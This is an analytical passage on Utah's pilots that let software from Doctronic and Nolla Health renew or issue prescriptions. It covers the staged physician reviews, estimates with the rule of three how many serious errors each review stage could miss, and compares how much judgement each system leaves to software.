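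A later pilot in Utah goes beyond renewals: since 5 October 2026, software from Nolla Health, a company that started in Norway, has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the software's decisions after they are made. From then on, physicians check a weekly sample.

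Doctronic says its system agrees with physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The company's figure predates the pilot, so it doesn't measure how the software renews prescriptions without supervision. It also doesn't distinguish minor disagreements, such as preferring a 30-day renewal to a 90-day one, from serious ones, such as renewing a drug that had become dangerous for the patient. The most useful results from Utah would be how many of the first 250 renewals in each class the physicians rejected, and why.

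In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The state answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, and the pilot was still running in August.

### How much the review stages can show

The rule of three shows how much the early stages can establish. The middle column assumes that physicians find no serious errors and would have noticed any that occurred:

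| Review | Highest likely rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Nolla patients | 3% | 37% |
| 250 Doctronic renewals in one class | 1.2% | 8% |
| 500 Nolla patients | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Nolla's first stage could therefore easily miss a serious error that affects one patient in 100. The second stage would probably reveal it, but only after some patients had received the wrong treatment. This may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would be much harder to defend for Doctronic's psychiatric drugs. Utah does require more reviews for those drugs before the software can act alone, but 250 renewals across a drug class might include very few of a particular drug.

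Reviewing a sample of renewals afterwards finds problems slowly. With a random 10% sample, about ten harmful renewals would occur, on average, for each one a reviewer sees. Physicians may also become less careful after approving many routine cases in a row, as Claude Code users did when approving commands.

The number of patients is meaningful only if someone decides beforehand how many corrections would delay the next stage and what would bring back full review. A model update could be one reason to return to full review, since it would in principle restart the count.

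### What each approval fixes and what the software decides

| | UpDoc | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help patients follow an insulin plan | Renew existing prescriptions | Prescribe for acne |
| Permitted actions | Instructions from the clinician's plan, up to a maximum dose | 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of 191 drugs | A short list of skin treatments |
| Patients | Adults with type 2 diabetes | People who already have a prescription | People seeking acne treatment |
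| Supervision | A clinician sets the plan and can follow the patient's progress | Full review of 250 renewals per class, then about 10% | Full review of 100 patients, later review up to 500, then a weekly sample |
| Left to the software | How to talk to the patient and, probably, how to interpret the replies | Whether a renewal is still appropriate | Whether to treat, and with which product |

In all three cases a program could enforce the permitted actions exactly, but someone or something still has to judge whether a permitted prescription is right for the patient. UpDoc leaves the least judgement to software, because a clinician has already chosen the treatment and the rule for changing it. Doctronic's software starts from a clinician's earlier decision but has to judge whether it is still right, while Nolla's software has to make the first decision itself.

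These decisions rely largely on what the patient reports. Someone who wants a renewal may not mention a new side effect, or may not connect it with the drug. Doctors face the same problem, though they can sometimes examine the patient or notice that an answer doesn't fit. A short list of mild treatments makes a wrong choice less harmful, but a patient whose rash isn't acne could still use a harmless cream for weeks before anyone looks for the real cause.
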